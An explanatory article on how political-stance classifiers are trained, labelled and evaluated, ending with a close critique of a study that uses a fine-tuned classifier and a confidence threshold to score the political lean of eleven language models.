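# Automatic classifiers of political stance in text, and who labels their training data

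## What a political-stance classifier does and how one is trained

A political-stance classifier is a model that assigns a political label to a piece of text, such as "left" or "right", or "agrees" or "disagrees" with a claim. Political scientists use these models to sort manifestos, speeches, news articles and social-media posts in quantities too large for a team to read. Researchers have recently also used them to measure the political leaning of AI systems' written answers. To train most of these models, people supply labeled texts, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. What a classifier measures therefore depends on who chose the labels and what question they thought they were answering.

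### Four questions about one sentence

Take the sentence "Congress should abolish the death tax". The tax is the US federal tax on large inheritances, officially the estate tax.

The sentence's stance is whether it agrees or disagrees with a stated claim. It disagrees, for example, with the claim that the United States should keep taxing large inheritances. Its ideology, or political leaning, is where it falls on a left-right scale. Most people would place it on the right, because cutting taxes on inherited wealth is a standard aim of the economic right. Partisanship means attachment to a party, and the sentence doesn't show which party its author supports, if any. The author may well be a Republican, but some Democrats and plenty of people with no party dislike the tax too. Slant means favouring one side through the choice of words or facts. According to *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality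 and the Bias of News Media* (2021), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro found that Republicans and the media close to them wrote "death tax" where Democrats wrote "estate tax". The economists used such phrases to compute a slant index for 433 newspapers.

Small changes to the sentence can make the answers differ. "Congress should abolish the estate tax" expresses the same stance without the loaded phrase, while "The Senate votes on the death tax on Tuesday" uses the phrase but expresses no stance.

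*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, so somebody has to state the proposition first. Burnham distinguishes stance from sentiment, the emotional tone of a text. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" has a positive tone but opposes Trump. Under this definition, guessing a person's party, or their views on abortion, from texts about something else does not count as stance detection. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) describes ideology as a stable system of ideas that a group shares, whereas stance varies from person to person and always needs a target. A classifier for stances on the estate tax is therefore no use for an essay about policing. Adding up stances on many claims gets closer to measuring ideology, but then somebody must decide which answer to each claim counts as left.

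Researchers often use party as a substitute for ideology because party records are easy to get. The substitution works well in the US Congress. *More Voices Than Ever?* (2011) scored news outlets once by the party of the legislators they covered and once by those legislators' left-right positions, estimated from their votes, and the two scores correlated at 0.958. But that finding is about outlets and members of Congress, and it gives little reason to think that any one sentence from a party member expresses the party's ideology. If posts are labelled by their author's party, a Republican's post about a football match is labelled Republican even if it has no political content.

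Daffara and colleagues point out that bias detection commonly establishes that a text is skewed without giving the direction. The direction also may not be left or right. *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2017), for example, sorted outlets covering the conflict in Ukraine into pro-Ukrainian, independent Russian and pro-Russian-government.

### Why one left-right line may not be enough

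Political scientists usually divide ideology into an economic dimension (taxes, welfare, state ownership) and a cultural one (immigration, sexual morality, the role of women). Parties tend to be on the same side of both, but voters often are not. In many countries, people with conservative cultural views lean slightly to the left on the economy, and economic and cultural views line up mainly among politically engaged people in richer, less traditional societies. An annotator who must place "Raise pensions and stop immigration" on a single left-right scale could therefore reasonably choose left, right or centre.

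The meanings of the words also differ between countries. RECENS's *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics and co-authors* (2025) describes a study of 30 European countries by Dömötör Gere, Dávid Kollár and Ádám Stefkovics. They used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people. Since everyone rates the same people, differences in the ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale. The vignettes dealt with cultural matters, and their average positions, the distance between them and even their order varied by country.

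Other work finds less variation. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* found fairly small differences among Western European citizens once the survey described left and right in terms of policy. *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who place parties on the economic scale. Their corrected scores correlated at 0.992 with the raw ones, though discrepancies were larger between world regions than within them. The problem therefore seems worst where ordinary people rate cultural positions. A labelling project could reasonably spell out policies and score the economic and cultural dimensions separately, instead of relying on the words "left" and "right".

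### Fine-tuning, step by step

Many current classifiers start from BERT, which Google released in 2018, or from a successor such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa. These models are encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Only the next stage, fine-tuning, needs human labels.

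The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. In *BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa?*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give the example of "training", which becomes "train" and "ing". The program also places a classification marker in front of the text.

Each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and twelve layers revise all the vectors together. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes how strongly every token relates to every other and mixes their vectors accordingly. "Right" therefore ends up with a different vector in "the right to vote" than in "the far right".

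By convention, the vector $h$ at the opening marker after the last layer stands for the whole text. Devlin and colleagues note that $h$ is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Behrendt and colleagues that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that $h$ leaves out. BERT also takes at most 512 tokens, and many news articles are longer. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) recommends fine-tuning as a starting point for most political scientists and uses ModernBERT, a model from late 2024 that takes 8,192 tokens.

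A linear layer now converts $h$ into one score per label:

$$z = Wh + b$$

With three labels (agrees, neutral, disagrees), $W$ is a table of 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers and $b$ has three more. These are the only new parameters, next to the roughly 110 million already in the encoder. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. It assumes that exactly one label applies. Meher classifies terrorist attacks, which can be of several types at once, and so estimates a separate probability that each label applies. The same method would let a classifier label a text as both economically left and culturally right.

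Training compares these probabilities with the labels that people supplied. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over $N$ texts, where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,\,y_i}$$

If the annotator chose "agrees" in the example above, the loss for that text is −log 0.79, or about 0.24. If the annotator chose "disagrees", the loss is about 3.24, and the algorithm changes the model much more. The formula doesn't distinguish a mistaken model from a mistaken annotator, so a wrong label changes the parameters just as a correct one does, and the change is larger when the model was more confident in the right answer.

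The algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter, including those in the encoder, would affect the loss, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Devlin and colleagues did this with 32 texts at a time and went through the data three times (called "epochs"). They tried four learning rates and kept the best. Their larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted training several times from different random settings.

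A model with this many parameters can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore divide the labelled texts into a training set, a validation set and a test set, commonly in a 70-15-15 or 60-20-20 split according to Burnham. They update the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera stop once the loss on held-out text starts to rise. The test set stays untouched until the end. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) uses validation data only to choose which saved version of the model to keep, and takes every reported score from the test set. A test set from the same batch of texts does not show how well the model does on other kinds of text.

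### Zero-shot classification by entailment

Fine-tuning needs new labelled examples for every new question. Zero-shot classification avoids this by reducing every question to whether a text entails a given sentence, meaning that a person who read the text would conclude that the sentence is probably true. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) trained BERT on general collections of sentence pairs. They then rewrote each label as a sentence, such as "this text is about sports", and used the model to predict whether the text entailed it.

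Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, in *Less Annotating, More Classifying*, illustrate the task with the hypothesis "The EU is trustworthy". A text that praises the EU for keeping its promises makes it true, and one in which the EU has betrayed its partners makes it false. If the traitor is the United States, the hypothesis is neutral. To classify the inheritance-tax sentence, a researcher would write one hypothesis for each label: "The author of this text supports abolishing the estate tax", the same with "opposes", and a neutral version. The model receives the text with each hypothesis $s_k$ in turn, and the label with the highest probability wins:

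$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k P(\text{entailed} \mid \text{text}, s_k)$$

The number of hypotheses can change the label. Burnham notes that with three hypotheses the model may return "supports" even when no probability reaches one half, whereas with "supports" as the only hypothesis, the result would have been "does not support". The wording of a hypothesis made little difference. Nine synonymous phrasings of support for Trump scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Model size mattered much more, as the small, base and large versions of DeBERTa scored 0.15, 0.40 and 0.65 on the same texts.

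The method works poorly when the label depends on something the text leaves unsaid. For example, the hypothesis above can work only if the model associates "death tax" with "estate tax". In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) expect good results when the text is short, the label follows from the text alone, and the concept is commonly understood, such as support for a politician. The hypothesis "The author of this text is left-wing" doesn't fit those conditions well.

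Zero-shot classifiers also depend on human annotators. Crowd workers, whom an online platform pays per task, wrote and labelled most of the sentence pairs used to train entailment models. Laurer and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.28 million pairs. Burnham and colleagues added a collection of 201,691 political documents and kept only texts on which the original human label and a large language model's label agreed. They wanted cleaner labels, but the filter probably also removed many of the texts that people find hard to label.

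### How many labelled texts fine-tuning needs

In 2023 Laurer and colleagues tested how much labelled data different models need, using eight tasks from five political-science datasets, three of them about stances in party manifestos. They trained the models on increasingly large random samples. An entailment model with 500 labelled texts did about as well as older word-counting methods with around 5,000. Between 100 and 2,500 texts, its average lead over those methods was 10.7 to 18.3 percentage points of macro F1, a measure defined below. It also beat an ordinary BERT-style model with 1,000 texts or fewer, but the two converged from about 2,000 on. Only four of the datasets were large enough to test beyond 2,500 texts, so the figure of 5,000 is rough. The entailment model did well on stances towards the military and less well on "traditional morality", which ranges from family values to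 unseemly behaviour.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera similarly suggest 200 to 500 texts per category, and Burnham suggests at least 1,000 to 2,000 in all, spread evenly over the labels. Burnham and colleagues later found that their larger entailment model needed only 10 labelled tweets to match a conventional classifier trained on about 2,000 at identifying posts that played down the danger of COVID-19.

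More labels usually help. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chae and Davidson found this for stances towards politicians on social media. In *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, Wang, Qu and Ye (2024) found that RoBERTa's accuracy on economic news rose from 71.1 percent with 200 training texts to 73.9 percent with 1,000. GPT-4o, a large language model from the same year, did equally well with two examples per label in its instructions. On party manifestos with eight topics, though, RoBERTa reached 53.9 percent with 200 texts, while GPT-4o reached at most 48.8 percent. Training on a small set of labels can also make a model worse. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports that when the smaller GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned to label articles left, centre or right, its macro F1 fell from 51.9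 without fine-tuning to 33.4 with 150 articles and 25.0 with 300. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33.

### Where the text comes from and where the label comes from

A classifier's training data consists of text and labels, which can come from different sources. "Trained on Twitter data" refers to the source of the text and "trained on expert data" to the source of the labels, so both descriptions can apply to the same classifier, though people sometimes present them as alternatives.

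An annotator is a person who reads texts and assigns labels to them. Some annotators are crowd workers, who usually have no training in the subject, and others are experts, who have a degree in it or long training for the task. The boundary between the two varies by study. A curated label is one assigned by annotators who follow written instructions. A proxy label comes from something other than a reading of the text, such as its author's party or a rating of its publisher.

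Some tweet datasets have curated labels. Burnham's test data include 1,135 tweets about Trump, and two annotators labeled each text, with a third to settle disagreements. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use 2,076 tweets from US state legislatures and state parties that three research assistants read and coded as civil or uncivil. News articles sometimes have proxy labels instead. In *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises*, the researchers read 20 or more articles from each outlet, looked up who owned it, and gave every article the label of its outlet, so they labeled most articles without reading them. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) scores newspaper articles by adding up weights for two-word phrases typical of each party, and counts any article with a total above zero as Republican.

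If a model trained on tweets labelled by party does worse than one trained on speeches coded by political scientists, the cause may be the tweets, which are short and full of allusions, or the party labels, which are weak evidence of what a given tweet expresses. The comparison changes both the text and the labels, so it cannot show which is responsible. To find out, a researcher has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

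### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Here is an invented test. A model and an annotator each decide whether 100 posts support abolishing the estate tax.

| | Model: supports | Model: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: supports | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Annotator: does not | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two agree on 90 posts out of 100, which sounds good. But the model found only 2 of the 10 supportive posts. Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, here 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the true positives that the model finds, here 2 out of 10, or 0.20. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

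$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.20}{0.70} \approx 0.29$$

For the label "does not", precision is 88/96 and recall is 88/90, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two labels' F1 scores, 0.62, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. A model that answered "does not" every time would also be right on 90 posts, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47. Laurer and colleagues prefer macro F1 because always choosing the most common label would have given more than 90 percent accuracy on three of their eight tasks. Performance on rare labels is also hard to improve. Meher weighted the rarest type of attack about 136 times as heavily as the most common type in the loss, and the model still could not classify the rare types reliably.

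Now replace the model in the table with a second annotator. The question becomes how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, and Cohen's kappa answers it. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected if each person kept their own share of "supports" but handed out labels at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

One annotator labels 10 percent of the posts "supports" and the other labels 4 percent that way. By chance, they would agree on "supports" for 0.10 × 0.04 of the posts and on "does not" for 0.90 × 0.96, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.868. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Almost all of the 90 percent agreement came from posts that hardly anyone would call supportive.

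Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still and starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 0.10 in the table. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from pairs drawn at random from all 200 labels (14 "supports" and 186 "does not"), which is 0.131. Alpha is again 0.24. It is more useful when annotators have skipped some texts, or when left against right should count as a bigger disagreement than left against centre, because it can handle both.

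The three assistants who coded the 2,076 tweets for civility agreed 75 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.591, which Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call moderate. The final label was the majority's choice, so a model trained on it has no information about which tweets were disputed. Burnham and colleagues checked 400 labels from GPT-4o by hand and agreed with 92.5 percent of them, for a kappa of 0.85. Kappa is hard to compare across datasets because equally careful annotators will get a lower value where one label is rare.

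### Why agreement is not proof

Kappa and alpha measure reliability, which is whether different people give the same text the same label. Validity is whether the label captures what it is supposed to. Labels can be reliable without being valid. If every annotator marked the cheerful tweet about Trump leaving the White House as "positive towards Trump", kappa would be perfect, but every label would be wrong because the annotators had recorded the tweet's tone instead of its stance.

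Proxy labels make it easy to overlook the gap between consistent labels and correct ones. Two assistants who look up an outlet in the same table of ratings will always agree, but the rating may not describe the article. *Generative Entity-to-Entity Stance Detection with Knowledge Graph Augmentation* (2022) examined stances towards politicians in news stories and found left-leaning outlets about as positive towards Republicans (15.8 percent) as towards Democrats (15.4 percent), though their negative coverage was less even. An outlet's leaning therefore gives some information about its articles, but a model trained to predict it may learn house style or choice of topic instead of stance.

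Low agreement can result from gaps in annotators' background knowledge as well as from carelessness. Burnham gives two tweets from a widely used dataset that both side with the television network Univision, which had quarrelled with Trump. One is labelled "against Trump" and the other "neutral", apparently because only some annotators knew about the quarrel. In Burnham's own data, annotators disagreed on 19.5 percent of the texts that mentioned Trump by name and 34.0 percent of those that did not. More background knowledge could help in these cases, and Burnham suggests training expert coders when a text requires more context than crowd workers can learn quickly. This supports using annotators who know about the events in question, and a degree in political science may or may not provide that knowledge.

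A high F1 shows that the model reproduces the annotators' judgements, since the test labels usually come from the same people, under the same instructions, as the training labels. Like a high kappa, it does not show whether those judgements are about ideology, stance or something else. To find out, researchers have to read the texts on which model and annotators differ, have people with different training or politics label a sample again, or compare the results with a measure that does not come from the text, such as legislators' votes.

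## A classifier for the political answers of AI systems

Researchers often measure an AI system's political lean by giving it statements from a political questionnaire and counting how often it agrees with each side. Large language models reply in sentences, and a study can collect tens of thousands of replies, so researchers use a stance classifier to label each reply as agreeing or disagreeing. People label each statement as left or right beforehand, so the classifier only needs to detect agreement. A formula then combines the two sets of labels into a score.

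Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) worked this way in *Only a Little to the Left*. They reported a macro F1 of 0.93 for their classifier, but only for the answers that remained after they excluded the roughly one-third it had classified with low confidence.

### The off-the-shelf detector

They built on *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), which placed 14 language models on a social and an economic scale using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. BERT and similar models cannot write a reply, so they filled in the blank in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "oppose". The other models wrote a free response to each statement, and a stance detector classified its stance.

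For the detector, Feng and colleagues used the entailment model BART-large-MNLI zero-shot. It chose between agreement and disagreement and, like the questionnaire, had no neutral option.

To check the detector, three graduate students in the United States, all with some knowledge of language technology and US politics, labelled 110 randomly chosen responses. They found a clear stance in 80 and judged the other 30 unclear. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85. The detector classified 97 percent of the 80 clear responses correctly. Some replies from models of this period were ambiguous. For example, GPT-2's response to the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker began "There is a great diversity of women entrepreneurs", which hints at disagreement without stating it.

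The detector assigns a probability, usually called its confidence, to the label it chooses. Confidence averaged 0.90 on the clear responses and 0.76 on the unclear ones, so Feng and colleagues discarded every response with a confidence under 0.9. This must also have removed some clear responses, since their average was only 0.90.

The 97 percent figure is the detector's accuracy at choosing between two labels after people have set the difficult cases aside. It is a good result for that task, but it is little evidence of how the detector would do on a mixed batch in which many answers are balanced, evasive or off the subject.

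### How 89 statements became 88,110 answers

Faulborn and colleagues wanted better questions as well as a better classifier. They object that the Political Compass Test has little documentation of how its writers developed and tested the statements. Some are loaded, and some are irrelevant to politics, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things". The team kept the test for comparison and added statements about political leaning from the joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running academic surveys, for a total of 89 statements. If these include all 62 from the Political Compass Test, 27 come from the academic surveys.

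GPT-4 then wrote two new versions of each statement, a paraphrase and one that expressed the opposite political position. One author checked all 178 new sentences and found two failures, which GPT-4 corrected on request. The team swapped the labels "agree" and "disagree" for the opposite version, so a model with a consistent position should get the same label on the original and both new versions.

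The swap works only if the reversed sentence is a true opposite, which is sometimes doubtful. One original statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. Its reversal is that it is "crucial" to have a democratic leader who works "cohesively" with parliament. A person could reject the first and also disagree with the second because it is too strongly worded, and the swap would count that second disagreement as support for the strong leader.

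Ten different openings went in front of the statements. One asked for a rating from 1 to 5, several asked for a response or an opinion, and two asked whether the statement was true. Another told the model that the user "would be really happy" to have its opinion, and one was simply blank. Three versions and ten openings make 30 prompts for each statement. The team ran every prompt three times on 11 models:

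$$89 \times 30 \times 3 \times 11 = 88{,}110$$

The abstract by Faulborn and colleagues in the conference proceedings gives the same numbers of models and answers. The agreement and accuracy figures below come from the preprint.

Because GPT-4 wrote the reworded statements and was also one of the models tested, the team repeated the rewording with Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta. They call the differences negligible, which is fair for most models, but the scores of two Falcon models on the reworded statements moved by about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

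### Why the team fine-tuned

Faulborn and colleagues first tried the BART model that Feng and colleagues had used, but it did badly on their own test answers. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, fine-tuning roughly doubled the macro F1, to 0.93, and about five times as many answers met the threshold. Before fine-tuning, the model must therefore have scored a little under 0.5, and only on the answers that met the threshold, perhaps 13 percent of the data.

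The team does not explain why a detector that was right 97 percent of the time in 2023 failed here. The most likely reason is that the task had changed. Their classifier had to assign one of four labels (agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated) to whatever the models wrote. Of the 182 test answers in their published results, 88 are neutral or unrelated. A detector with only the labels "agree" and "disagree" could get at most the other 94 right, or 52 percent. The answers also came from different models, including chat models. A polite answer that grants both sides a point before mildly agreeing is harder to classify than "I strongly agree with this statement", which is how one version of GPT-3 responded in the 2023 study.

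For the training set, the team drew four answers at random for each combination of 30 prompts and 11 models, a total of 1,320 answers, or 1.5 percent of the data. Each model contributed 120 answers, so none could dominate the training. One author labelled them all, which took more work than the fine-tuning, which ran in less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

For the test set, two authors independently labelled another 264 randomly chosen answers. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.68, and they settled the disagreements by discussion. If the four labels were about equally common, this kappa means that they initially agreed on roughly 76 percent of the answers and disagreed on about 63 answers. Deciding whether a language model agrees with a sentence is evidently difficult, even for people who designed the study and knew exactly what the labels meant.

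Using a single annotator for the training set is common practice, and the team cites guides that recommend it, but it meant that the classifier learned one person's labeling habits. If this author tended to label lukewarm agreement as neutral, the classifier would learn to do the same, and the test would reveal the habit only if the second test annotator didn't share it and disputed the label.

| | Feng and colleagues | Faulborn and colleagues |
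|---|---|---|
| Detector | BART-large-MNLI, zero-shot | fine-tuned on 1,320 answers |
| Labels | agree, disagree | agree, disagree, neutral, unrelated |
| Answers that people checked | 110 | 264 |
| Annotators | three graduate students | two authors |
| Kappa | 0.85 (Fleiss) | 0.68 (Cohen) |
| Answers behind the main score | 80 | 182 |
| Main score | 97% accuracy | macro F1 of 0.93 |

The two kappas are not a fair comparison of annotators who knew US politics with annotators who didn't, because they come from different answers by different models, and annotators have more ways to disagree with four labels than with two.

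### Two annotators with different degrees

Two authors labeled all 89 statements by hand, noting whether agreeing with each one reflects the left or the right and whether it concerns economic or cultural issues. One had taken a first degree in political science, while the other's was in cognitive science. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for left versus right and 0.76 for economic versus cultural.

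If about half of the statements were left-wing, a kappa of 0.77 means that the two labelers agreed on roughly 79 of the 89 statements and differed on ten. This is some evidence that a person without a politics degree can sort short, explicit survey statements much like a person with one.

This is weak evidence, though. There was only one annotator of each kind, so any difference between them could be personal. They wrote the paper together and had presumably talked at length about what they meant by left and right, which would raise their agreement whatever they had studied. They also didn't compare their labels with any outside standard, so the evidence can't show whose labels were better.

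Some of the ten or so disagreements may have had nothing to do with knowledge. The Political Compass Test includes the statement "There is now a worrying fusion of information and entertainment", and even an annotator who knew a lot of political science might not be able to say which side it belongs to. The sensible label would be "neither", but the annotators had to choose between left and right.

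A proper test of expertise would need several people with political training and several without, none of them involved in the study, and a standard to check them against, which parliamentary votes might provide. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the votes that language models cast on parliamentary business with the documented votes of parties, so party votes replace the annotators' judgements used in a questionnaire study. It criticises existing tests for relying on a few dozen statements chosen by experts and for giving results that small changes of wording can alter. The study still uses expert judgement at a later stage, when it places models and parties on the scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, for which political scientists rate parties.

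The models gave 990 answers to each statement (30 prompts, three runs, 11 models), so a mistake in labeling one statement can put up to 990 answers on the wrong side, far more than the single observation affected by a mistake about one answer. The 89 statement labels are therefore a good place to start checking the study, and reviewing them takes an afternoon.

### What the score of 0.93 covers

The team gives precision, recall and F1 for each label:

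| | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with this label | 55 | 39 | 46 | 42 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The four F1 scores average 0.93, so these are the results behind the main figure. The lowest score is 0.92 in the table but 0.94 in the accompanying text. The top row adds up to 182, although the two authors had labelled 264 answers. The missing 82 are 31 percent of the test set, and the team discarded about 33 percent of the full dataset for low confidence, so the 82 are almost certainly the test answers that fell below the threshold.

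These figures imply that the classifier labelled 170 of the 182 answers correctly, an accuracy of 93 percent, and that its kappa with the authors' agreed labels was 0.91. This can't be fairly compared with the kappa of 0.68 between the authors themselves. The authors had to label all 264 answers, while the classifier's score leaves out the 82 on which its confidence was lowest. The classifier was also scored against labels that the authors had already settled by discussion.

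We don't know how well the classifier would have done on those 82. If it had labelled half of them correctly, its accuracy on the whole test set would have been about 80 percent. The team plotted F1 against the threshold, which is good practice because it lets readers see how much data is discarded to reach a given score. But other researchers will quote only the score at the 0.9 threshold.

The classifier's mistakes also made the models seem slightly more likely to disagree than they were. It labeled 44 answers "disagree" when the authors had found 39, and 51 "agree" when they had found 55.

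The test was easy in one respect, because its 264 answers came from the same 11 models, prompts and 89 statements as the training set. The training set contained an average of about 15 labelled answers to each statement. The score of 0.93 is evidence that the classifier can label the rest of this collection, which is what the team needed.

### From labels to a bias score

For the statements on one side of politics, call it $d$, let $A$ be the number of answers that agree, $D$ the number that disagree and $N$ the number that are neutral. Unrelated answers don't count. The bias towards that side is the share that agrees minus the share that disagrees:

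$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}$$

The total score takes the difference between the two sides and halves it:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The score runs from −1, for a model that agrees with every left-wing statement and disagrees with every right-wing one, to 1, for a model that does the reverse. The team calculates separate scores for economic and cultural statements.

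Take an invented model with 100 valid answers on each side. For left-wing statements, 60 answers agree, 25 disagree and 15 are neutral, so its left bias is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. For right-wing statements, 30 agree, 50 disagree and 20 are neutral, which gives 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. The total is

$$\frac{-0.20 - 0.35}{2} = -0.275$$

and the model leans moderately to the left.

A model that agreed with everything would have the same bias towards both sides, so the subtraction would give it a score of zero. The subtraction also mostly cancels out the classifier's slight preference for "disagree" if that preference is equally strong on left-wing and right-wing statements.

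The drawback is that very different models can score zero. One may give neutral answers throughout, another may agree with whatever it reads, and a third may take strong left-wing positions on some issues and equally strong right-wing ones on others. Faulborn and colleagues accept this because they take ideology to be stable and consistent, so they count a model that argues for both sides as having no ideology and no bias. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asks whether models that score in the exact middle hold varied positions that average out or are consistently centrist. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study should also report the three shares used to calculate it.

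### What happens when unclear answers disappear

An answer stays in the data only if the classifier gives its label a probability of at least 0.9. Single-digit ratings were an exception. The classifier's confidence in these was only in the 0.8 range, so the team converted 1 and 2 to "disagree", 3 to "neutral" and 4 and 5 to "agree" by rule. The formula also drops unrelated answers. Of the 264 test answers, only 140 would count towards a bias score. If the test set is typical, the published scores use little more than half of the 88,110 answers.

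Losing data at random would only make the estimates less precise. But a confidence threshold removes a particular kind of answer, and Feng and colleagues had chosen theirs precisely because low confidence went with unclear responses. A model that often hedges will lose more answers than a blunt one. The invented model from above shows how this can change its score even though its answers stay the same:

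| What the classifier discards | Left-wing statements (agree, disagree, neutral) | Right-wing statements (agree, disagree, neutral) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60, 25, 15 | 30, 50, 20 | −0.275 |
| all neutral answers | 60, 25, 0 | 30, 50, 0 | −0.331 |
| 40 percent of disagreements | 60, 15, 15 | 30, 30, 20 | −0.250 |
| half of the agreements with left-wing statements | 30, 25, 15 | 30, 50, 20 | −0.136 |

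The last row could describe a model that supports left-wing statements but qualifies its support so heavily that the classifier rarely classifies it with high confidence. Four models with identical opinions would rank in four different places, and the one ranked most left-wing would score more than twice as far from zero as the one ranked least left-wing.

The discarded answers could also change the result. Suppose the classifier dropped 50 answers on each side, leaving the 100 valid ones. If the dropped answers were all neutral, the true score would be −0.18 instead of −0.275. If they all pointed the same political way, it could be as low as −0.52 or as high as 0.15. These extremes are unlikely in practice, but they show that losing one third of the answers can be enough to change the sign of a moderate score.

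This matters in the study because the losses were uneven. The team reports that a large portion of the base models' answers either fell below the threshold or were unrelated to the statement. Base models have only learned to continue text, whereas instruction-tuned models have been further trained to follow requests, so it is unsurprising that base models often gave unrelated answers. The team attributes the base models' wider confidence intervals to these lost answers. It calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing 10,000 random samples from the data and recalculating the score each time. This shows how much the score might vary by chance among the remaining answers, but gives no information about the lost ones.

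Wachter et al. (2025) treat avoidance as a separate result. They first measure whether a model avoids answering, then estimate the leaning of the answers it does give, using models they fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative as reference points. On an inventory of 105 items, ordinary models often avoided engaging with ideological prompts, which Wachter et al. believe calls earlier claims of partisan bias into question. A study that discards answers below a confidence threshold should at least report the share discarded for each model and recalculate the scores with those answers counted as neutral. Statistical corrections for classifier error can also help, but only if people have labelled a random sample that includes the low-confidence answers.

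### Instruction-tuned models leaned left

None of the 11 models scored clearly to the right. In all three open-weight families (Llama, Falcon and Mistral), the base versions scored around zero and the instruction-tuned versions scored further left. The number of parameters made little difference. GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 leaned considerably to the left. The most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the end of the scale, and the team doesn't regard any of them as extremist.

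Some of this depends on the questionnaire. The Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look more biased than the academic survey statements did, and it exaggerated the cultural bias of several smaller models. The two sets of questions produced similar rankings, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of how well two rankings match, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.6 for cultural bias and 0.71 for economic bias. The wording of the statements matters. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with the survey statement that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Many people would accept both statements.

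The opening of the prompt also affected the answers, especially those of base models. The smaller Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when prompted to give an opinion and strongly right when prompted with "please respond". A study that used only one of these openings could have reported either result, depending on the opening. The instruction-tuned models, apart from GPT-3.5, varied less and leaned left under nearly every opening.

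Asking for a rating from 1 to 5, as many earlier studies had done, was a poor substitute for free text. For eight of the 11 models, the rating prompt gave a bias quite different from the average of the other prompts, and the shifts went in no consistent direction. Answer formats are still disputed. The post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* objects to a Washington Post test that limited chatbots to 30 words in simple language, arguing that hardly any real user does this. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that asking models political questions gives unstable results and makes comparisons between models unreliable. They propose including human survey answers in the prompt as context.

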